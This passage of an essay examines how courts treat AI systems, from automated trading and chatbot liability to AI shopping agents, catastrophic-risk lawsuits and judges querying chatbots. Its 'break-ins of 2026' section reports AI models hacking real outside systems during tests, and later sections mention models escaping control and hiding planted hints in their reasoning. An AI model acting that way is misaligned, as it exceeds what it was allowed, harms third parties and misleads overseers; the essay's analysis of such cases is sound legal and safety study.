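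Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the deal, and argued that B2C2 would then have realized something was wrong. Chief Justice Menon, writing for four of the five judges, called this "wholly artificial", because both sides had agreed to let programs trade for them. He preferred an English case about software that sold insurance, in which the judge had drawn on an older ruling about a ticket machine in a parking lot. Under that ruling, the machine's owner makes an offer by leaving it ready to take money, and is bound without knowing who will use it.

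Menon then looked to the programmer's knowledge. The software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and he wrote that it would "do just what it was programmed to do". A court should therefore ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer meant to take advantage of this. Anything the programmer or the person running the software learned before the contract was made would also count. Boonen had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had never seen a real possibility that anyone would pay it. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

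This approach works for a fixed program because a person wrote the rule and can explain why. Boonen typed in the number 10 himself. In terms of the three questions, he specified the act but did not foresee when it would happen.

The approach works less well for a trained model. The important fact in *Quoine* was that a person had specified the program's behavior, which usually isn't true of a trained model. Whether a program is deterministic is a separate question from whether its behavior is predictable. A developer can remove the random element from a language model's choice of tokens, so that a prompt produces much the same answer every time, and still not know beforehand what that answer will be. Conversely, Calo points out that a program that multiplies its input by a random number is not deterministic but will never do anything surprising.

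Suppose a firm trains a trading model to maximize profit, and the model turns out to offer absurd prices whenever a rival's system fails. Nobody wrote that rule, so there is no programmer's purpose to examine. Menon's test would still apply to a firm that noticed the pattern and left the model running. A firm that never checked would have a good chance of keeping the money, unless a court held that the firm should have known and had behaved unconscionably.

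Judge Mance, dissenting, took an approach that would work for either kind of program. He asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades when they happened. Any human trader would have seen a fundamental mistake. B2C2 saw one the next morning, when it wrote to Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had yet relied on them to their detriment. The disadvantage of his approach is that traders could not be sure an automated deal was final until humans had looked at it.

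The ruling doesn't meet the distortion test. Menon described B2C2's software correctly and limited his rule to deterministic programs. He also rejected Quoine's argument because the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of their contracts. But a later court could mistakenly apply the rule to a trained model because it is also software.

### The airline's chatbot and the hiring software

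In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected an argument that resembled the android fallacy. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

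Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers couldn't know whether a person had written the wrong answer or a model had generated it. This made no difference, because an airline can foresee that a chatbot answering questions about fares will sometimes be wrong and that customers will rely on it. Even if the chatbot had been very like a person, Air Canada would probably have lost, because companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers.

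The software's independence matters more in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every one turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. "Agent" here means a person or firm with authority to act for someone else, not an AI agent.

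In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court for Northern California, allowed Mobley to argue that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, making it their agent. In this theory the agent is the company, and the software is only the means by which it allegedly did the job. Lin blurred this distinction slightly when she wrote that the statutes treat delegating to an "automated agent" no differently from delegating to a live human, but no one suggested that Mobley could sue a program.

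Lin's reasoning depended on Mobley's allegation that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way" and took part in deciding whom to reject. A company that sells spreadsheet software doesn't become an employer's agent when the employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants. If the evidence shows that Workday's software only applied rules the employers had set, Workday will look much more like that company. A false belief about how much the software decides could therefore change the result. Lin had not adopted such a belief, because at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

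### Who enters the store when an AI agent shops?

In 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its web browser, Comet. Comet includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which can log into a customer's Amazon account, look for products and order them. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization.

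In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon. She found that Amazon had probably not authorized the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A lawyer called this "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (McCarthy, 2026). Chesney had not asked whether the Assistant is more like a browser or a human helper.

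The appeals judges raised this question at a hearing in June. Judge Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", as Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*. Judge Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as working like an efficient human shopper, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

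On August 4 the court canceled Chesney's order without choosing between these comparisons. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the statute applies to persons, and that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result and stressed how narrow it was. Smith wrote that the court was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

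This argument depended less on calling the Assistant a tool than it seems to. Amazon had sued Perplexity, and a company counts as a person under the statute, so the judges still had to decide whose tool the Assistant was. They based that decision on how the system works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The customer's browser, not Perplexity's servers, then contacts Amazon. The court took this description largely from an amicus brief by EFF and others, which it said explained the system "most clearly", according to EFF.

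Smith's statement in the opinion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" is misleading. Smith's reason was that it needs directions from the customer and instructions from Perplexity's servers, which could easily make a reader think that somebody at Perplexity approves each click. The customer does set the task, but the server instructions come from Perplexity's AI, so they are part of the agent's own decision-making rather than supervision.

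The ruling probably doesn't meet the distortion test, because the judges knew that Perplexity's servers chose the steps and held that sending instructions is not the same as entering. They also reasoned that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its customers might be committing a crime by helping, and they doubted that Congress had wanted this. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

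The result may depend more on where the software runs than on how independently it acts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out that a court might treat an agent differently if it contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. The two products could look identical to a shopper, and the same model could choose the same steps in both. The court asked which computer sent the request, which Orin Kerr would call the external view, whereas Tung's image of a key describes what the customer experiences.

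The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, noted that the opinion encourages courts to examine what an AI company does to help its users but doesn't specify how much help would make the company responsible. He also wondered what happens to the users. The court said Amazon could still regulate them through its terms of service, so a customer who sends in an agent might be breaking a contract.

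Amazon asked the court to reconsider, complaining that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### The break-ins of 2026

While judges were considering a shopping assistant, other AI agents were entering computers that nobody had meant them to access. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings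 were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents don't fit the idea of a machine that does exactly what it is told. The testers had told the models to attack something, but no person had picked the outside systems as targets or worked out how to get in. A clearer warning might not have stopped the models either. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examines a separate case in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person.

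The incidents don't support the android fallacy either. A system can select a target without having a mind that a court could blame, and treating the model as the wrongdoer would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Both mistakes can excuse the developer. A judge who thinks software only follows orders may accept that the developer had no reason to expect it to do anything else, and a judge who sees the model as an independent person may decide that the developer wasn't responsible for it.

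If the owner of one of these systems sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a court following *Amazon v. Perplexity* would treat the model as a tool and look for the person or company using it. A security test has no customer, so the only candidate would be whoever ran the test. But the statute requires intentional access without authorization, and the testers meant to attack only a simulation. Calo anticipated this gap in 2016, when he warned that victims of emergent behavior might suffer real harm without the law being able to identify a perpetrator.

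A claim for negligence would be more promising, because it doesn't require intent. The owner would have to show that the testers should have foreseen this kind of harm, but not which system the model would enter. Before the summer of 2026, a company might have argued that nobody expected a model to leave a test and attack a stranger's computer. That argument will be much harder to make now that several developers have disclosed such cases.

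## How do courts treat claims that AI could be catastrophic?

Unlike the owner of a hacked computer, who can prove that something happened, people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe are asking a court to act on an event that has never occurred. Several rules let judges reject these claims without deciding whether they are true. Some of those rules mattered in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard in April and May 2026.

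### A dispute about a charity

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave about $40 million to get it started. He later sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. OpenAI replied that he wanted to weaken a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

Before the trial, Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case went on. She called his claim that he would suffer irreparable harm a "stretch" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). She refused the order because it was "a toss-up" whether anyone had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

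The dangers of AI came up at the trial because Musk said they were his reason for starting OpenAI. On April 28 he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", and said he wanted "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like Star Trek", not "a Terminator outcome" (Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026)). He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year. Musk's fears helped explain why he gave the money, whether or not they were justified.

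### What the expert could tell the jury

Evidence in a US court has to be relevant, meaning it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to make jurors decide for a bad reason, such as fear.

Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. He offered four opinions:

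1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, despite the risks.
4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become "potentially catastrophic".

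At a hearing in March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which comes to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyers replied that they cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

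In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the first three opinions. She rejected OpenAI's argument that they were irrelevant, even though Russell had not examined the company's safety practices. She excluded the fourth because Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities in his report as his own, and an expert may not serve as a "conduit" for hearsay (other people's out-of-court statements). She added that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value so far as it relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

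Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried again on April 30, before the jury came in. "We all could die because of AI," he said, and told the judge that experts worldwide agreed. She replied that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, though she thought a federal court might hold one someday.

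Russell testified on May 4 about dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbots whose users become attached to them and spiral into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also described cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety" because the first company to build AGI would have a very big advantage. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that he was the only expert Musk called to address the technology directly, and that his evidence did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular commitment.

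On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). Such a deadline depends on when a plaintiff knew or should have known about the alleged wrong, so testimony from Russell about extinction would not have helped Musk.

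### Was the film to blame?

One explanation for the judge's limits is that the jury could decide what the founders of a charity promised without knowing whether AI might kill everyone. This was her main point on April 30, and it seems right. But it does not fully explain her written order. There she found Russell's evidence about risk relevant and excluded his fourth opinion because of how he had supported it. If he had given his own estimate and explained how he reached it, the hearsay objection would no longer have applied. OpenAI would still have attacked his method, and it is hard to say what method would be reliable for estimating the risk of an unprecedented event.

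The other explanation is that a film made a serious claim easier to dismiss. Musk's mention of the Terminator can't have led Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the fourth opinion, because she had excluded it almost five weeks earlier. His testimony might still have made her less patient when Molo raised the subject again, but the evidence for that is weak, since she gave other reasons and had already ruled.

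The film had a clearer effect on how journalists described the ruling. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* presents the judge's remark "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case" as a rebuke to Musk for his "Terminator talk". NTD connects the same argument to Russell's testimony. Someone who read only the A.V. Club article would think the judge had just dismissed talk of a movie, when she had also limited what Russell, a leading scientist, could say.

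Because of the limits, jurors heard a businessman say, with the help of a film, that AI could kill everyone, but they did not hear a computer scientist explain how that might happen and face cross-examination about it. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network decides to exterminate humanity, but the misalignment that Russell described requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not hostility. A juror who knew only the film could easily believe, wrongly, that AI is safe as long as it does not hate us, though that mistake had no bearing on the deadline.

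### Suing to stop a particle collider

Courts dismiss some cases for lack of standing before anyone argues about evidence. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, a link between the injury and the defendant's actions, and a likelihood that a ruling would help.

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to use the collider, near Geneva, to smash particles together at record energies. The plaintiffs said it might create a small black hole that the Earth would fall into, turn the planet into an exotic form of matter called a strangelet, or set off a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole. The US government, which had helped pay for the collider, submitted a CERN safety review that found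 "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii considered whether the government had to write an environmental impact statement, under the same statute as in *Heckler*. She dismissed the case without deciding who was right about the physics. The duty applies only to major federal actions, and the United States had contributed $531 million, by its own account less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. But she did not mock the case, and wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists".

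On appeal, the Ninth Circuit relied on standing instead in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences" and that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. It added that a ruling for Wagner would not have stopped the collider, because CERN, which ran it, was not a party to the case.

Standing is a poor filter for claims that AI could be catastrophic, because judges can mean two different things by "speculative". A harm may be improbable although experts understand it well, or experts may disagree about whether it can happen at all. Judges have sometimes accepted small, well-understood risks as grounds to sue. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, because scientists expected two to four of the group's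 nearly half a million members to get skin cancer as a result. The Supreme Court was less receptive to statistical arguments in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), where it refused to let a group sue merely because some of its many members would probably visit the affected forests. Mank (2011) discusses whether the pesticide decision survived *Summers*. He had earlier proposed that judges ask whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm.

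Opponents of a claim can also argue that a harm to everybody is not particular to the plaintiff. Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), in a brief for physicists including two Nobel prize winners, argued that the claim against the collider contained "no particularized injury". This argument is odd because the end of the world would injure Wagner as much as anyone. The Supreme Court has held that many people can share an injury as long as it is concrete.

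Criminal courts screen protesters' claims about AI's dangers in a similar way. Someone who blocks an AI company's entrance and pleads necessity generally has to show that they acted to prevent an imminent harm and had no reasonable legal alternative. If the judge thinks the evidence could not prove this, the judge may keep the defense from the jury, which would then not consider how dangerous AI is.

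### Tiny chances and experts with a stake

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) tried to work out what a court should do if it could not avoid deciding whether CERN's collider was safe. He found that suits against the collider had failed elsewhere too. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights sent an email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. No court had ruled on the collider's safety.

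Johnson first considered whether courts have the power to stop something merely because it is too risky. They rarely do, since lawmakers and regulators usually deal with safety, but he found a useful precedent from 1946. A coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railroad. The trial judge refused to stop the company, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only if it fell as a train went by. The appeals court reversed the ruling, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

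Nobody can take "at whatever odds" literally, because running a railroad also gambles with human life. The trial judge in the coal case had found that the ground would probably slip, so the doubt was about whether a train would be underneath when it did. In the collider case, scientists disagreed about whether the dangerous event could happen at all. The fear of AI falls between the two, because AI agents have already broken into strangers' computers, but experts disagree about whether more capable ones would cause a catastrophe.

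Plaintiffs who want to stop something before trial ask for a preliminary injunction. Under one test Johnson examined, they must raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip "sharply" in their favor. The loss of the planet outweighs any delay to physics, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge cannot determine that by checking the calculations. Johnson spent much longer on the subject than a judge could and still did not feel able to say which side was right.

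Multiplying the probability of a disaster by its cost does not solve the problem. Suppose a court values each of seven billion lives at $10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all then has an expected cost of $70 billion, about twelve times what the government said the collider cost to build. A plaintiff could then stop almost anything by describing a large enough disaster, unless the judge had good reason to think the probability was far below one in a million. Johnson noted that the harm tends to "swamp" even an enormous discount for improbability.

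Judges normally turn to experts, but Johnson thought most of the experts in this case feared for either their livelihoods or their lives. The usual tests of reliability did not help either. One of them is whether a theory can be tested, and the plaintiffs' theory could be confirmed only by destroying the Earth. Years of safe operation would not strictly prove CERN right, because the next collision might be different.

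Johnson therefore suggested that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusions. He proposed checking whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might contain errors, whether the people involved had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or influence had affected them. A generalist can make at least some of these checks, as the judges in *Heckler* did when they asked whether an agency had studied a risk properly.

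The approach has limits. A sloppy safety review does not make a machine dangerous, and a judge who finds that a review was sloppy still has to decide whether to order a pause. The approach also undervalues evidence that does not depend on a disputed theory. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic as the collider's for billions of years, and that the Earth and many dense stars are still here, but AI has no comparable natural record.

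The federal test has become harder for plaintiffs to meet since Johnson's example. In November 2008, in a case about Navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. A plaintiff who claims a 5 percent chance of extinction fails that test as worded, however serious the questions are.

### Asking a court to halt AI

The trial that Gonzalez Rogers imagined may come in a state court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a Florida judge to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists some of the incidents Florida relied on, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and attempts to hack US government websites.

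Because OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported a slowdown, Florida's lawyers wrote that the leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The image implies that OpenAI had consented to the order, but the company said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A judge would have to consider whether an order was still needed despite the pause, since OpenAI could resume training.

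Eight states sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they asked for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)). The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful or unfair business practices, and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares.

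The nonprofits avoid some of the obstacles that stopped the collider suits. They have sued the companies that build the models, and state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. But a private plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The state's highest court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. A court could therefore let the nonprofits sue over money they have already spent, without first deciding whether a catastrophe is imminent.

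They would then have to prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they object to, for which the likely evidence varies in strength:

| Practice | Evidence a court could use | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The developers' own incident reports | Whether safer testing would be enough |
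| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Incident reports and repeated tests by outside evaluators | How often newer models do it |
| Letting AI systems improve themselves | Internal records and testimony from staff | Whether control gets worse as a result |
| Developing AGI or superintelligence | Companies' plans and predictions | What counts as either, and which law forbids it |
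| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Leaders' estimates and expert opinion | How likely a catastrophe is |

The strongest evidence concerns the break-ins, which have already happened and can be understood without the help of fiction. But it best supports a narrow order, such as keeping models off the internet during security tests. To justify stopping all development, the nonprofits would need to prove that no narrower measure could keep more capable models under control.

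Their main evidence of a larger danger is what company leaders have said. According to Bot Mutiny, they quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

Russell's fourth opinion failed partly because it used borrowed estimates like these, but the hearsay rules let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against that company. The nonprofits could therefore use Amodei's estimate against Anthropic, though they could not normally use it to prove the danger in their case against Google. Judges decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury, so there would be less reason to worry about frightening jurors. The dangers of AI would also clearly be relevant.

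Admitting a statement into evidence doesn't make it accurate. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which suggests he was partly joking. Amodei's figure appears to be a personal judgment, not a measurement. A warning against one's own interest usually deserves some weight, and CERN's scientists, by contrast, had said their machine was safe. But a company leader who calls a product powerful enough to end the world may also be trying to impress investors. The judge would still need experts to explain how a model could cause a catastrophe, what evidence supports each step, and which safeguards have worked. The judge would then face Johnson's problem again, because many of the people who know the most about these models work for the defendants and own shares in them, while some of the leading critics have campaigned for years to slow AI down.

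The companies could answer that a halt would be dangerous too. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that President Trump has favored rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. Ross Intelligence made a similar argument in its copyright appeal, telling the judges in March that new court filings by Anthropic against the Defense Department confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). A San Francisco judge would have to weigh such an argument, because deciding on an injunction means comparing the harm from granting it with the harm from refusing it. An order against five American developers would not bind their competitors in China, so the judge would have to estimate how much danger it would remove.

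## Does using a chatbot give judges a better picture?

Judges can test a chatbot themselves, as they could not with CERN's collider. Using one might therefore give them a better picture of what AI can do than comparing it to a pupil, a tool or the Terminator. Since 2024, a few American judges have tried chatbots while working on a case and published what they typed.

### A trampoline and a robbery

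A child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline that James Snell had installed, and his insurer refused to cover the claim. Snell's policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it, and courts normally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer without deciding what the word meant. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

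Judge Kevin Newsom joined that ruling but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping". He checked dictionaries but was still unsure whether landscaping has to involve plants or be done for looks. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why and distrusted the reaction. So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. He asked Google's Bard the same two questions.

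ChatGPT's definition of landscaping included paths, fences and water features, and it classified the trampoline as landscaping. Bard's answer was yes under a broad definition and no under a narrow one, and it added that "There is no right or wrong answer." Newsom summed up both models as indicating that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes much the same point as Bard's reply, objecting that Newsom's method assumes there is one correct answer.

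Newsom thought language models could help because their developers train them on an enormous range of everyday writing. They are also cheap to use, and a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they picked one dictionary over another. He acknowledged that the models' answers can include invented facts and may not reflect how some groups speak. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT's answer described only a sled, although in parts of the South the word also means a knitted cap. He concluded with "a pretty firm 'maybe'" and saw models as one aid among several. He also decided that he probably should not have asked about the trampoline itself. He now thought judges should use a model to help define the word, then apply it themselves.

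He went further a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and federal sentencing guidelines increase the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom agreed that precedent required the court to uphold the longer sentence, but he thought the precedents were wrong, and he asked ChatGPT and Claude what "physically restrained" ordinarily means.

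When he asked Claude a second time, the wording of its answer changed, which, he wrote, "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". A printed dictionary doesn't do that. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but he found a common core, that someone restrains a person physically by touching them or by using a device or other object. (One of Claude's answers also listed blocking a person's path, which fits that summary less well.)

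Newsom learned that chatbots usually choose words with some deliberate randomness. He came to see the variation as a strength, because people stopped on the street would also give slightly different definitions. That doesn't follow, because ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one person than answers from ten people. Their spread also depends partly on a setting that the developer chooses. Lowering it to zero makes the answers nearly identical without changing how much English speakers disagree.

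### The dog in the hot car

Judges on both sides quoted ChatGPT in *Ross v. United States* (2025), a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case unrelated to Ross Intelligence. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although prosecutors had not shown how hot the car became and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine". The main question on appeal was whether common knowledge could make up for the missing evidence.

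Judge Deahl, dissenting, thought a chatbot could help. He asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car under the conditions in the case, and it answered with an unequivocal yes. He then asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, the facts of an older case in which the court had reversed a conviction. ChatGPT answered that it depends. Deahl admitted that a chatbot is a poor guide to what people commonly know, since it can also supply facts few people know, such as that element 41 is niobium. But he thought a belief's truth was some evidence that it was common knowledge.

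Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, replied by citing another precedent, in which the court had held that the evidence did not prove a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT's estimate of the car's likely value was $3,000 to $5,000. Shanker suggested that if the confidence of ChatGPT's answers were a good test, the court would have decided that case differently. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the answer was that this depended on the car's condition and mileage.

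Two judges asked about the same car, and each got an answer that suited his argument. Deahl's question about Cinnamon also left out the shade of a nearby tree, which the majority considered important and he considered negligible. Anyone who writes a question has to choose which facts to include, and in *Ross* those facts were in dispute.

The court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The majority based its decision on the lack of evidence about this dog and this car, not on ChatGPT. Judge Howard, concurring, praised both colleagues for using the tool without letting it decide for them. He was more worried about secrecy, because a judge who uploads the briefs before the court has announced who will hear a case could reveal the assignment to anyone with access to the data.

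### What a few questions can't show

A single good or bad answer shows that a model can produce such an answer, but not how often it will. If a model made a serious mistake one time in twenty, ten tries would contain no serious mistakes about 60 percent of the time. Newsom's 30 tries also used a single wording, so they couldn't show what would happen if a lawyer phrased the question differently.

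*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS unit is a car "accessory", and asked about each in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some added a "not", and others reversed the order of the options. The study tested GPT-4 and 14 models with public weights, and compared their answers with the judgments of 1,338 American English speakers from an earlier study. Small changes in format could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers matched people's moderately at best.

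This is strong evidence against asking a model to settle a coverage dispute, as Newsom did with his second question in *Snell*. It is weaker evidence against asking for a definition, which the study did not test, and it can't show how newer models would perform. Newsom's reason for trusting definitions was that the model draws on how millions of people use a word. Purushothama and colleagues think it more likely that a model imitates what people have written about the word, including in dictionaries. If so, a chatbot that agrees with the dictionary may only be repeating it.

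Models also change faster than case law. Google had replaced Bard before the court published *Snell*, and developers have since replaced the models used in *Deleon*. The opinions are still being discussed, as in *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (*Colorado Lawyer*, August 2026), which covers Newsom's proposal.

Asking the model about itself may not get around these limits, because a model can produce a plausible description of its own workings without having examined them. Prosecutors in *Heppner* asked Claude whether it could give legal advice. Deahl did something similar when he asked whether ChatGPT could say something beyond a reasonable doubt, and Newsom mentioned a proposal to ask models how confident they are.

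Researchers have tested such descriptions by inserting a chosen concept into a model's internal calculations, then asking the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes report the change correctly, but that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Models' explanations of their answers have a similar weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, but mentioned using them less than half the time in their written reasoning.

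Newsom expected a chatbot to behave like a printed dictionary, and learned that it didn't by asking it the same question twice. He couldn't test his comparison with a street survey this way, because that requires answers from actual people. When Judge Alsup assessed nine lines of Java, he drew on his experience of writing such code, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the questions and answers. A conversation about "landscaping" also reveals almost nothing about what an AI agent will do with a web browser and a long task.

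### Cases that don't exist

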